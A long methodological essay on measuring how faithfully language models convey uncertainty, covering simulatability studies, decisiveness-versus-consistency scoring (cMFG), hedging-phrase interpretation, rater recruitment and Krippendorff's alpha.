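Researchers have used a similar method to test whether a model's explanation helps people predict its behaviour. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer a changed question, or concludes that there is no way to tell. A good explanation should apply to many different new questions and lead to correct predictions on them. Unlike in the estimation format, the person predicts a single answer to a different question, rather than a set of shares.

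Later versions add a baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it, and the difference measures what the explanation contributed.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran such a test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer (attributed to a "robot") and a changed version of the question. Hong and Roth asked them to predict the robot's answer to the changed version and told them not to give their own view of the correct answer. The volunteers did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

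The explanations made people much more confident in their predictions of the model, raising average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The gain in accuracy may be due to chance. Each phase had about 700 predictions, and if they were independent, the two-point difference would be smaller than its standard error of 2.6 points. Hong and Roth warn that the study has limited power to detect small effects.

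The type of changed question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. When the new question came with extra supporting facts, accuracy went from 76% to 82%. When it reversed an assumption behind the original question, accuracy went from 36% to 40%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Many volunteers expected the model to repeat its first answer, and the explanations often didn't address the condition that had changed.

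Several volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation included a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. One reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

For the estimation format, this suggests two precautions. Researchers shouldn't ask readers how well a summary helped them, or at least shouldn't treat the reply as a measure of faithfulness. Readers should also give estimates both before and after they see the summary. Otherwise researchers would credit the summary with what readers already knew. The first estimate draws readers' attention to their own beliefs, so a separate group that sees only the question would be a cleaner baseline, though more expensive.

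### Writing the summary oneself

Raters can also write a summary of the sampled answers instead of judging one. Researchers can then see what people think belongs in a summary, including whether they use percentages or words, which rare answers they drop and how much detail they keep. If most writers leave out answers that occur only once, a fault list that penalises the omission does not match what people want.

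The text doesn't come with a number, so someone has to score it. Kirchhof and colleagues wrote summaries by hand for 334 items from Natural Questions and scored them with their automatic measure. The human-written summaries of Qwen2.5 72B Instruct's answers averaged 90 thousandths, and those the model wrote after being given a set of its own sampled answers averaged 88 (lower is better).

Kirchhof and colleagues describe the two scores as matching. On their main set of Natural Questions items, the same model's greedy answers scored 89 and its summaries of ten sampled answers scored 84, so the two-point gap is fairly small but not negligible. The human score of 90 can't be compared directly with the greedy score of 89, because it comes from a separate set of 334 questions, on which the model's own summaries scored worse than on the main set.

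The comparison is weak evidence that models summarise answers as well as people do. The human writers were researchers who knew what the measure rewards, not ordinary raters. The measure also ignores length, so a person who leaves out a rare answer or an unimportant detail to keep the text readable gets a worse score, even if readers would prefer the shorter text.

Human writers have also done somewhat poorly at the related task of summarizing product reviews. Malon measured opinion prevalence, roughly the average share of reviews that support each sentence in a summary, with no credit for repeated or trivial sentences. Each of the 32 products in the test had eight reviews and three human-written summaries. The human summaries scored between 0.22 and 0.24, while sentences picked at random from the reviews scored between 0.18 and 0.19. A program that repeatedly added whichever sentence most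 improved the score reached 0.47.

Malon attributes the weak human result to the effort of remembering, comparing and counting opinions. That is plausible, but the comparison puts the writers at a disadvantage. Other researchers had collected the summaries before this measure existed, whereas the program was built to maximise it. A summary earns points only for common opinions, so a writer who faithfully reports a minority view loses points. An automatic classifier determined which reviews supported which sentences. Counting ten one-line answers is also much easier than counting opinions across eight reviews. Still, the result is a good reason to check a human-written summary against the counts before treating it as the correct one.

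### Combining formats

Researchers can use several of these formats with the same person on the same question, but estimation must come first, because nobody can estimate the shares naively after seeing the sampled answers. The person can then see the answers, fill in the fault list for two summaries and choose between them.

Collecting both the ticks and the choice shows how each rater weighs the faults. A rater who ticks "answer missing" for the greedy answer and "order wrong" for the flipped summary, then picks the greedy answer, evidently minds the wrong order more. Over many pairs, researchers can estimate these weights and find out whether a vote split because raters had different priorities or because someone overlooked a fault, which they can't tell from the choices alone.

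The fault list may change the choice by drawing attention to faults the rater would otherwise have ignored. A study could measure this by having half the raters choose before they see the list. The full sequence also takes several times as long as a single choice, so it makes more sense to run it on a few dozen questions and use the results to write better instructions for a larger study.

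## Rating the wording and the consistency separately

In 2024, Yona and colleagues introduced a method that uses two separate judgements. One rates how confident a claim sounds, and the other determines whether each sampled answer contradicts the claim. The gap between the two results gives the faithfulness score, so nobody has to judge directly whether the stated confidence matches the model's answers.

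### From two judgements to one score

The method starts by splitting a response into claims. "Obama is a politician, and I think he was born in 1961" makes two, one stated flatly and one hedged. Each claim gets two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is how confident the claim sounds, which Yona and colleagues define as the probability a reader would give the claim judging only from the response. Intrinsic confidence is the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the claim:

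$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{sampled answers that contradict } A}{\text{all sampled answers}}$$

For a response with $n$ claims $A_1, \dots, A_n$, faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two scores:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |\mathrm{dec}(A_j) - \mathrm{conf}(A_j)|$$

In the Nobel example, suppose the response is "It was probably Röntgen." Three of the seven sampled answers name someone else, so intrinsic confidence is 4/7, or 0.57. If a rater judges that the wording conveys a confidence of 0.7, the gap is 0.13 and faithfulness is 0.87. If the response is instead "It was Röntgen" and the rater judges its confidence to be 1, the gap is 0.43 and faithfulness is 0.57.

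Seven answers are too few to tell whether a gap of 0.13 is real, because the standard error of the 0.57 is 0.19. Yona and colleagues drew 20 answers per question, which would reduce the standard error to 0.11.

Rating the two separately makes each rater's job easier. The rater who scores the wording never sees the sampled answers, while the one who looks for contradictions can ignore the hedges and doesn't need to know who won the prize. Neither has to weigh a missing answer against a wrong order, which makes choosing between summaries hard. But the number of judgements grows quickly, since one claim and 20 sampled answers require 21 judgements.

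The formula also has a conceptual problem, because it subtracts one quantity from the other as if they were the same kind. Decisiveness is a probability that the claim is true, while intrinsic confidence is a rate of repetition. In 2026, Yona and colleagues wrote that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. I doubt that many readers hear it that way, since most people take "probably Röntgen" to be about who won the prize.

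### Borderline contradictions and refusals

With 20 sampled answers, each contradiction lowers intrinsic confidence by 0.05, so several borderline judgments can change the score substantially. In their instructions for the LLM judge, Yona and colleagues treat "right winger" and "striker" as contradictory answers about David Beckham's usual position. They also treat two answers about varicose veins as contradictory, although the veins could both become enlarged and be irritated by something. Human raters would also need examples like these, and some would disagree with them.

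Refusals cause a bigger distortion. Yona and colleagues' judge counts a sampled answer such as "I don't know" as no contradiction. If a model named Röntgen twice and declined to answer 18 times, its intrinsic confidence in Röntgen would be 1. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) instead count a verdict of neither yes nor no as half a contradiction, which would lower the confidence in this example to 0.55.

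One of Liu and colleagues' examples of a mismatch looks wrong. When asked who wrote *The New Troy*, GPT-4o-mini replied that the author was uncertain and that the title might refer to various works. Nearly all its sampled answers said much the same. The judge treated "the author is uncertain" as the claim and rated it perfectly consistent with those answers, so intrinsic confidence was 1. It scored decisiveness at 0.35 because the wording sounds unsure. This produces a gap of 0.65, even though the response describes the sampled answers very well. A person comparing them directly would probably notice that.

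Anyone copying Liu and colleagues' procedure should also check how they drew the 20 answers. They say they used beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing at random, so the share of contradictions among the 20 would not match the share in the answer distribution. Yet the samples they print contain many identical answers, as random draws would.

### What a claim-by-claim score misses

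The score covers only the claims a response makes, so a response isn't penalized for leaving answers out. The following table applies the score to the Nobel example, assuming that raters interpret a flat statement as 1, "probably" and "most likely" as 0.7, and "possibly" as 0.5.

| Response | Gap for each claim | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably Röntgen" | Röntgen 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Names summary | Röntgen 0.13; Lorentz and Zeeman 0.21; Becquerel 0.36 | 0.77 |
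| Flipped summary | Becquerel 0.56; Lorentz and Zeeman 0.21; Röntgen 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Greedy answer | Röntgen 0.43 | 0.57 |

"Probably Röntgen" ranks first although it mentions neither of the other answers. The names summary loses points for mentioning both, because "possibly" overstates their shares of 29% and 14%. The flipped summary loses only another 0.05 for putting the wrong man first. Exact percentages would close every gap in the names summary and raise its score to 1, but "Röntgen, 57%" alone would also score 1.

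Adding claims that no sampled answer contradicts also raises the faithfulness score. Suppose the greedy answer goes on to state, again without hedging, that Röntgen discovered X-rays. Only two of the seven sampled answers mention X-rays, but none contradicts the claim, so its gap is 0. The average gap halves, and faithfulness rises from 0.57 to 0.79, even though the response is as overconfident about the prize as before.

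Yona and colleagues designed their tests for short answers that make a single claim, and they explicitly excluded doubt expressed by listing alternatives, as in "either x or y". The omissions matter less for such answers. When an answer summarizes a whole distribution, however, the score can't replace comparing the summary with the full set of sampled answers.

### Averaging over confidence levels

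Averaging faithfulness over many questions gives a score for the whole model, but that score depends heavily on how easy the questions are. If a model never hedges, the faithfulness of each answer equals its intrinsic confidence. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct gave the same answer every time on 85% of TriviaQA questions, so it would average at least 0.85 there even if it never hedged.

Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers by intrinsic confidence into ten equal bins from 0 to 1, average the faithfulness within each bin, and average the ten results. A model that never hedges gets about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, so its cMFG is 0.5 however easy the questions are.

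Each bin counts equally, even if it holds only a few answers. A study with human raters would therefore need questions across the whole range of confidence, including some where the sampled answers mostly contradict the response. If some bins are empty, the 0.5 no longer applies.

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for any model whose wording has nothing to do with its intrinsic confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, describe it in much the same way. This is correct for a model that never hedges, but not for one that hedges everything equally. If every answer sounds like $d$, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then

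$$\mathrm{cMFG} = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}.$$

This gives 0.5 at $d = 1$, 0.71 at $d = 0.7$, and 0.75 at $d = 0.5$. A model could score 0.71 by putting "probably" in front of every answer, even though the word would not show readers which answers vary.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets and found average cMFG scores between 0.36 and 0.54 when the prompt did not ask for hedging. When prompts told the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty and listed hedging phrases they could use, 14 models averaged between 0.63 and 0.69. A model would score higher than all of them by adding "probably" to every answer. The improvement may come partly from more hedging, and not only from hedging in the right places.

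Eikema and colleagues did better by training models on their own sampled answers, after adding hedges to each answer to match how often the other samples contradicted it. Their best score with verbal hedges was 0.80, and a version that outputs a number reached 0.81, both slightly above 0.75. Researchers who report cMFG should also report the correlation between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, which a constant hedge can't raise. In Liu and colleagues' tests with simpler prompts, this correlation was weak for most models. These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, but in 2026 Yona and colleagues still described language models as poor at conveying their uncertainty faithfully.

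### How researchers used people to check the judges

LLM judges made both kinds of judgement in all three papers, and people served mainly to check them.

| Paper | Judgement checked | Items | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | Decisiveness | 100 answers | Survey values for hedging phrases | Described as generally in agreement |
| Yona and colleagues | Contradiction | 100 examples | The researchers' own labels | Correlation of 0.97 in confidence scores |
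| Liu and colleagues | Decisiveness | 300 short answers | Survey averages for hedging phrases | Correlation of 0.67 |
| Liu and colleagues | Decisiveness | 800 texts | Human ratings of the texts | Correlation of 0.68 |
| Eikema and colleagues | Decisiveness | 100 answers | Manual labels that follow a word-to-number table | Rank correlation of 0.92 |
| Eikema and colleagues | Contradiction | 100 pairs of answers | Manual labels | 92% accuracy |

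None of these checks comes with a figure for how well the human labellers agreed with each other. Eikema and colleagues also don't say how many people did the labelling for their checks.

The checks against survey values are weaker than they look, because the people surveyed rated phrases alone and never read the answers. The researchers inserted a phrase such as "highly likely" into each model answer, had the judge score the answer, and compared the score with the numbers people had given that phrase in a 2023 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider. This works only if the phrase means the same in the sentence as it does alone. One worked example in Liu and colleagues' judge prompt is a sentence meaning that there is little chance that anyone but a certain Peruvian novelist directed a film. A reader would conclude that the novelist very probably directed it, but the example gives the sentence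 a decisiveness of 0.129, the survey average for "little chance".

Several other examples in that prompt also use survey averages, so the judge had already seen some of the answers it was tested on. Liu and colleagues also chose their setup from seven candidate judge models and several prompts, and they describe it in their accounts of the two checks as the highest-scoring combination. Both choices tend to inflate the 0.67. When Liu and colleagues ran Yona and colleagues' scoring setup on the same kind of answers, it reached a correlation of only 0.21.

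The 800 texts are a better test because people rated them directly. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) supplied the ratings, and the texts vary in length and subject. A correlation of 0.68 means the judge's scores account for a little under half of the variation in the human ratings. That may be good enough to compare averages over thousands of answers, but not to tell whether one answer has a gap of 0.13.

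Eikema and colleagues' labellers assigned decisiveness by following a table in which, for example, "likely" stands for 0.55 to 0.70. The 0.92 result therefore shows that GPT-5, their judge, can apply the table, but not that readers interpret the words that way.

The evidence on contradictions is better. If a judge with 92% accuracy made both kinds of error equally often, a true confidence of 0.57 would come out as 0.56, which hardly matters. A true confidence of 1 would come out as 0.92, so a model that always gives the same answer would appear somewhat uncertain. Liu and colleagues did not have humans check their consistency judgements, but relied on earlier work that had found a weaker model good enough for the task.

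### "It is impossible that he directed it"

The researchers also measured decisiveness with different questions. Yona and colleagues asked their judge to estimate, from the response alone, how likely the claim is to be true. Liu and colleagues used instructions adapted from Ghafouri and colleagues and asked their judge to rate how assertive the statement is, meaning how strongly and confidently it presents its case. The two questions should give similar numbers for "probably Röntgen".

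Ratings of assertiveness and likelihood can be opposite for negative phrases. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, a model trained by Eikema and colleagues replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, more than half of the model's replies used "impossible" or "almost impossible" to describe the answer they gave. Someone asked how assertive "It is impossible that he directed it" sounds could reasonably say 1, while someone asked how likely it is that he directed it would say 0.

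Such answers are faithful under the formula as long as the sampled answers mostly contradict the name. An ordinary reader would find them strange, because they sound like evidence against the name instead of a weak guess in its favour. They can also cause errors in the contradiction check, because a judge can mistake "almost impossible" for a denial. Eikema and colleagues had to tell GPT-5 to remove the hedges before comparing two answers, and human raters would need the same instruction. For decisiveness, it makes more sense to ask how likely the claim is, because only that question gives a number that fits the formula.

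### A preference test with three raters

In another test by Liu and colleagues, people came closer to judging the match themselves. Three graduate students who work with language models each judged 120 items, covering ten questions from each of four datasets, with each question answered by three models. For each item, they saw the question and two unlabeled sets of three responses in random order, one produced with a simple request to hedge and the other with one of the new prompts. They chose the set that conveyed the model's uncertainty in a more helpful, informative and reliable way, or declared a tie.

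Raters were told to ignore correctness, length and order, but they could take disagreement among the three responses as a sign of how certain the model was. All three raters first practised on 12 other items to clear up misunderstandings. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The new prompts won outright 83% of the time.

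This doesn't validate either of the two separate judgements, and it only partly tests faithfulness. A response can be helpful and informative without matching the answer distribution, and three responses are too few to show much of that distribution. In the Nobel example, three random answers would all name Röntgen 19% of the time, making the model look certain. The new prompts also supplied hedging phrases, so raters who preferred visible hedging would have agreed with one another just as well. The instructions are still worth borrowing, particularly the part that asks raters to ignore whether answers are true but notice whether they conflict.

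### How differently people hear "likely"

Sources assign different probabilities to the same hedging phrase, even when averages are reported to two decimals. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of 123 people, "likely" averaged 0.71, "probably" 0.69 and "probable" 0.68. Eikema and colleagues based their table on a 2022 meta-analysis by Hannah Vogel and colleagues, which combined earlier studies of 35 expressions. Their bands are 0.55 to 0.70 for "likely", 0.70 to 0.80 for "quite likely" and 0.80 to 0.90 for "very likely". The survey's average for "likely" falls in their band for "quite likely".

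Differences between individual readers are a larger problem, and averages hide them. The 95% confidence intervals in Vogel and colleagues' chart show how precisely each mean is known, and they narrow as researchers add data, even if readers disagree as much as ever. Yona and colleagues compared their judge's scores with the middle half of the survey responses, which leaves out about half the people.

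Literature reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person interprets words such as "likely" fairly consistently but that people differ substantially from one another. One person might take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance, and another at least 75%. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, reports very high variation in the numbers people assign to such terms. The ranges for different terms overlap considerably, and people sometimes reverse the terms' intended order. They also tend to give numbers that are too low for high probabilities and too high for low ones.

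To see the effect on the gap in the worked example, suppose the model answers "It was likely Röntgen" and its intrinsic confidence is still 0.57.

| Number a reader gives "likely" | Gap | The wording seems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.07 | Slightly too cautious |
| 0.63, the middle of Eikema and colleagues' band | 0.05 | Slightly too confident |
| 0.71, the survey average | 0.14 | Too confident |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | Too confident |

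The model's wording and its sampled answers are the same in every row, but the largest gap is more than three times the smallest, and readers disagree on the direction of the error. If readers treat "likely" as a minimum, someone who takes it to mean "at least 50%" finds 57% consistent with the word, while someone who takes it to mean "at least 75%" finds the statement wrong.

As with estimated shares, averaging the raters' numbers first would hide some of the error. Two raters who gave 0.50 and 0.75 would have a gap of 0.05 after their ratings were averaged, although their individual gaps average 0.13. An LLM judge returns one number, so it behaves like the averaged rater and makes the wording look more faithful than it is for the people reading it. A study with human raters should calculate each rater's gap and then report the average and spread of those gaps.

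Since each person interprets hedging phrases fairly consistently, researchers could also ask raters to put numbers on a list of these phrases beforehand. This would show whether a rater scored an answer unusually high because they always interpret "likely" that way or because of something else in the answer. The phrases should appear in trivia answers like those in the study, because context affects how people interpret them. For example, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, the perceived base rate of an event can change what a word means to people. The paper also notes that some studies dispute that people are consistent with themselves.

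Giving raters a conversion table is less promising. The food safety guidance reports that a table for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's terms only slightly reduced the mismatch between people's numbers and the official ones. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that people often ignore such guidelines. One format in its experiment with 924 participants put the range directly after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Adding the range could make decisiveness ratings more uniform, but the study would no longer measure how the model's own wording sounds, because raters would be reading the number.

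## Recruiting raters and measuring their agreement

Kirchhof and colleagues recruited raters for the SelfReflect user study through the TryRating platform. All the raters were English speakers in the United States and earned $18 an hour. Their instructions included two worked examples with hand-written summaries. Five people judged each task, and each person could do as many tasks as they wanted.

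To check the raters, the researchers hand-wrote summaries for twenty gold items to fit their definitions of good, nearly good and bad. Ten items formed an entrance exam with a pass mark of 80%, and the other ten appeared at intervals during the rating. 215 people passed the exam and went on to rate. If they judged every possible pair of summaries, they made 6,000 choices, an average of 28 each. At a minute and a half per choice, their wages would be about $2,700, not counting the exam.

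Kirchhof and colleagues don't report how many people failed the exam, how reliable individual raters were, or how the raters did on the later checks. They also don't say whether a few people did most of the rating, which the rules allowed.

### What an entrance exam filters out

A rater who guesses between two summaries on each of ten items has a (45 + 10 + 1)/1024, or about 5%, chance of getting at least eight right. An exam with that passing score keeps out most guessers but is much less effective at keeping out mediocre raters.

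| Exam | Guesser passes | Rater who is right 70% of the time passes | Rater who is right 90% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 8 right | 5% | 38% | 93% |
| 10 items, 9 right | 1% | 15% | 74% |
| 20 items, 16 right | 0.6% | 24% | 96% |

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) used the stricter pass mark. Its participants, recruited on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, had to score more than 80% on ten examples, so they needed at least nine right. As the table shows, this would turn away a quarter of the good raters. A longer exam with the original pass mark turns away fewer good raters and admits fewer poor ones.

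Later checks are still necessary, because people can take an exam carefully and then speed up. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten checks wrong, so one wrong answer shouldn't disqualify anyone. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of video question answering, discarded all the ratings of anyone who failed a check, but its checks were questions with obvious answers. A study needs such checks to catch people who aren't reading, and it also needs gold items, which can catch people who read carefully but misunderstand the task.

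The choice of gold items matters as much as their number. In some, like the A-road question, the majority answer should be wrong, to catch raters who rely on general knowledge. In others, the shorter summary should be the better one.

An exam also selects people who share the researchers' idea of a good summary. An applicant who prefers short answers might choose the nearly good summaries over the fuller good ones, and would fail after three such choices despite judging carefully. Agreement among the 215 admitted raters may therefore overstate agreement among people in general, especially when one summary is shorter and the other more complete.

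Whether this is a problem depends on the study's purpose. Researchers who want labels for testing an automatic measure need raters who apply one definition. Researchers who want to know how ordinary readers interpret a summary should screen only for attention.

### Crowd workers, freelancers and chatbots

A high approval rate on a crowdsourcing platform guarantees little about how carefully a worker will rate. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recruited people to rate summaries on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted only workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, but 62 of the 200 participants failed a check that told them in highlighted text to ignore the task and select particular answers. Only 26 passed the full qualification test, and 12 of those completed about another hour of rating.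 The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12, though the qualification test paid only about $2 an hour.

*LongEval* (2023) tested whether raters could tell if a summary contained a planted error. Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. The gap between the groups would probably be smaller for a set of ten one-line answers, which is much easier to check than a long text.

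Researchers can also train a small team. For *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), nine full-time annotators with no background in linguistics started with a pilot of 50 to 100 items. The researchers reviewed their ratings, told them about common errors and revised the instructions, while the annotators collected cases they found hard to judge. This approach would suit questions such as whether a summary may omit an answer that occurs only once. But annotators with the same training will pick up the same habits, so their agreement is little evidence of how other readers would judge.

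Pay varies widely. Raters earned $15 an hour in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) and an average of $8.23 in *PlaylistEval*. Neither study compared different rates of pay, so they don't show whether paying $18 an hour would improve judgements. Paying a fixed price per task rewards speed, which encourages raters to skip the sampled answers because that is the easiest way to save time.

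Some crowd workers use a language model to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts. From keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. They studied only this one writing task and were unsure whether the estimate applied to others. Choosing between two summaries takes one click, so a worker saves less effort by cheating, but researchers also have no text to examine.

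This kind of cheating would be especially harmful here because researchers use human ratings to test LLM judges. If the raters consult a language model, the test compares one model with another. Gold items may not catch this, since the LLM judge in Kirchhof and colleagues' tests also scored the good summary above the bad one 98% of the time. Researchers could at least record how long each choice takes and whether raters copy text from the page.

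### How Krippendorff's alpha works

Two people who choose at random between two summaries agree half the time, so a raw agreement of 60% or 70% is less impressive than it sounds. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, $D_o$, is how often two votes on the same task differ. The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is how often two votes drawn from the whole study differ, regardless of task. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative if votes on the same task differ more often than votes drawn from the whole study.

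Here is a small example with four tasks and five votes on each. Five votes form ten pairs.

| Task | Votes for left summary | Votes for right summary | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 of 10 |

Of the 40 pairs of votes on the same task, 10 differ, so the observed disagreement is 0.25. The four tasks together received 11 votes for the left summary and 9 for the right. These 20 votes form 190 pairs, of which 11 × 9 = 99 differ, so the expected disagreement is 99/190, or 0.521. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.521, or 0.52, although two raters on the same task agree 75% of the time.

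Alpha suits studies in which each person rates only some of the tasks, because it compares votes on the same task no matter who cast them. With the 215 raters and 1,200 tasks, for example, 6,000 votes would cover about 2% of the 258,000 possible rater-task pairs, and alpha could still be calculated. The number of votes can also differ between tasks. In the formula given in *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022), tasks with more votes count for more, and a task with only one vote doesn't count because there is no other vote to compare it with.

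Kirchhof and colleagues rejected Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa because each rater saw only a subset of the tasks. That rules out Cohen's kappa, which compares two particular people on items both have judged, but not Fleiss' kappa, which only requires the same number of votes on every task. Fleiss' kappa would have given nearly the same result as alpha. Alpha is still the safer choice because it also works if some tasks end up with four votes instead of five.

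For scores on a scale, Krippendorff's alpha can account for the size of a disagreement. The usual version for numerical scores, described in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022), squares each difference, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

Researchers don't agree on how high alpha should be. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports 0.571 for single grades on a scale from 0 to 4 and notes that this is below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable. The same value is "moderate" on the well-known scale that Hughes reproduces, though he warns against relying on any such scale. Alpha values from similar tasks are a better guide than labels like "moderate". For example, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found an alpha of only 0.25 when people made preference judgements.

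Alpha also measures the reliability of single votes, while researchers often use the majority vote, which can be far more reliable. Suppose each of five raters has an 80% chance of picking the better summary, independently of the others. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.36 if the better summary appears equally often on each side. The majority is right 94% of the time. Averaging had a similar effect in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, where the reliability of a panel's mean grade was 0.80. The gain disappears if raters make the same mistakes. For example, if all five always pick the longer text, the majority is wrong as often as any one of them.

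### The same votes can give 0 or 0.92

Suppose five raters each judge the same ten tasks, each comparing a good summary with a bad one, and 49 of their 50 votes go to the good summary. Alpha for these votes can be 0 or 0.92, depending on how the researchers code them.

| Votes coded as | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Left or right | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

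The observed disagreement is the same either way. The raters agree fully on nine tasks, and on the tenth, four of the ten pairs of votes differ, so the average is 0.04. If the votes are coded as "good" or "bad", 49 of the 1,225 possible pairs of votes across all tasks differ, which is also 0.04. The raters then agree no more often than expected by chance, because with 98% of votes coded "good", any two votes will almost always match.

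The second row assumes that the good summary was on the left in five tasks and on the right in the other five. The votes then split 24 to 26 between left and right, and expected disagreement rises to 0.51, close to what coin flips would give. This is the right baseline for judging whether people agree on which text is better.

If researchers record votes as "left" or "right" and the software shuffles the sides separately for each rater, raters who all prefer the same summary will seem to disagree. Researchers should instead number the two summaries 1 and 2 at random, once per task, and record the number of the summary each rater picks.

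Kirchhof and colleagues don't say how they coded the votes, but they almost certainly didn't label them "good" and "bad", because their alpha for pairs of good and bad summaries was 0.988. With those labels, alpha could be that high only if raters had agreed on the bad summary for a fair number of questions. *PlaylistEval* reports an alpha of 0.781, with 93% of ratings going to the answer that the benchmark's design favoured. If raters' errors were independent, coding votes by the answer's position would give an alpha of about 0.74, and coding them by whether the answer was favoured would give about 0, so its votes also seem more likely to have been coded by position.

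There is no such easy fix for a fault list, because "fault" and "no fault" aren't interchangeable labels. Annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* answered yes to one question only 11.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for those answers was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.846 because it depends less on how common each answer is. Both figures imply that two annotators gave the same answer about 88% of the time.

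The lower figure reflects real disagreement, since the same numbers imply that when one annotator said yes, a second did so only about half the time. Raters who tick a rare fault this inconsistently agree that most summaries don't have it, but they can't be relied on to find the ones that do. A study that uses a fault list should report both measures and how often raters tick each fault.

### How precise an alpha is

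An alpha based on a few tasks can change a lot when one of them is removed. In the four-task example, leaving out one task at a time gives alphas of 0.35, 0.20, 0.63 and 0.74. In a set of twelve items that Hughes analyses, removing the one item that split the raters raises alpha from 0.74 to 0.86.

Kirchhof and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by bootstrapping. In a typical bootstrap, the researcher draws tasks at random from the study's own data until there are as many as before, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recalculates alpha for the new set and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Kirchhof and colleagues used 100 repetitions, which is rather few, because each end of the interval then depends on the two or three most extreme results, and a computer can run thousands of repetitions quickly.

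The votes on a task have to stay together in each draw. If the researcher drew single votes and assigned them to tasks at random, alpha would be close to 0. In a study like SelfReflect, all the tasks about one question should stay together too. A question's six pairs share the same ten sampled answers, so a confusing set of answers affects all six. Treating 1,200 tasks as independent, when they come from only 200 questions, would probably make the interval too narrow.

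Resampling only the questions shows how alpha might change if the same raters judged new questions, but not how it might change with new raters. This matters if a few people cast most of the votes, since one prolific rater who prefers short summaries could affect hundreds of tasks. One bootstrap method in *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) therefore starts by resampling the raters. When a draw includes the same rater twice, researchers must not compare the two copies, because they always agree. A simpler check is to leave out one rater at a time. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha ranged only from 0.554 to 0.581 under this check.

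Ready-made software can also give misleading intervals. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes a software package for calculating alpha, reports that the bootstrap Krippendorff recommends produces 95% intervals that contain the true value only about 74% of the time. Hughes attributes this mostly to the procedure recalculating observed disagreement in each draw but keeping expected disagreement fixed, although both would vary in a new study. Recalculating both helps, but the intervals are still too narrow when there are few items. Hughes recommends the jackknife, which estimates uncertainty from how much alpha changes as each item is left out in turn. His simulations used at most 16 items, so the problem should be milder with 200 questions.

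### Agreement without accuracy

Raters can agree and still be wrong. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), five crowd workers and three experts, all of whom had written about automatic summarisation, scored summaries of 100 news articles. The crowd workers agreed with each other more (alpha = 0.49) than the experts did in their first round (alpha = 0.41), but the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to 0.

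In one example, experts and crowd workers rated two summaries of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover. For consistency with the article, the experts gave the accurate summary 5.0 out of 5 and the one with factual errors 2.0, while the crowd workers gave them 3.8 and 3.4. The crowd workers largely missed errors that the experts caught. However, experts make mistakes too, and many of their consistency scores were close to 5, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation.

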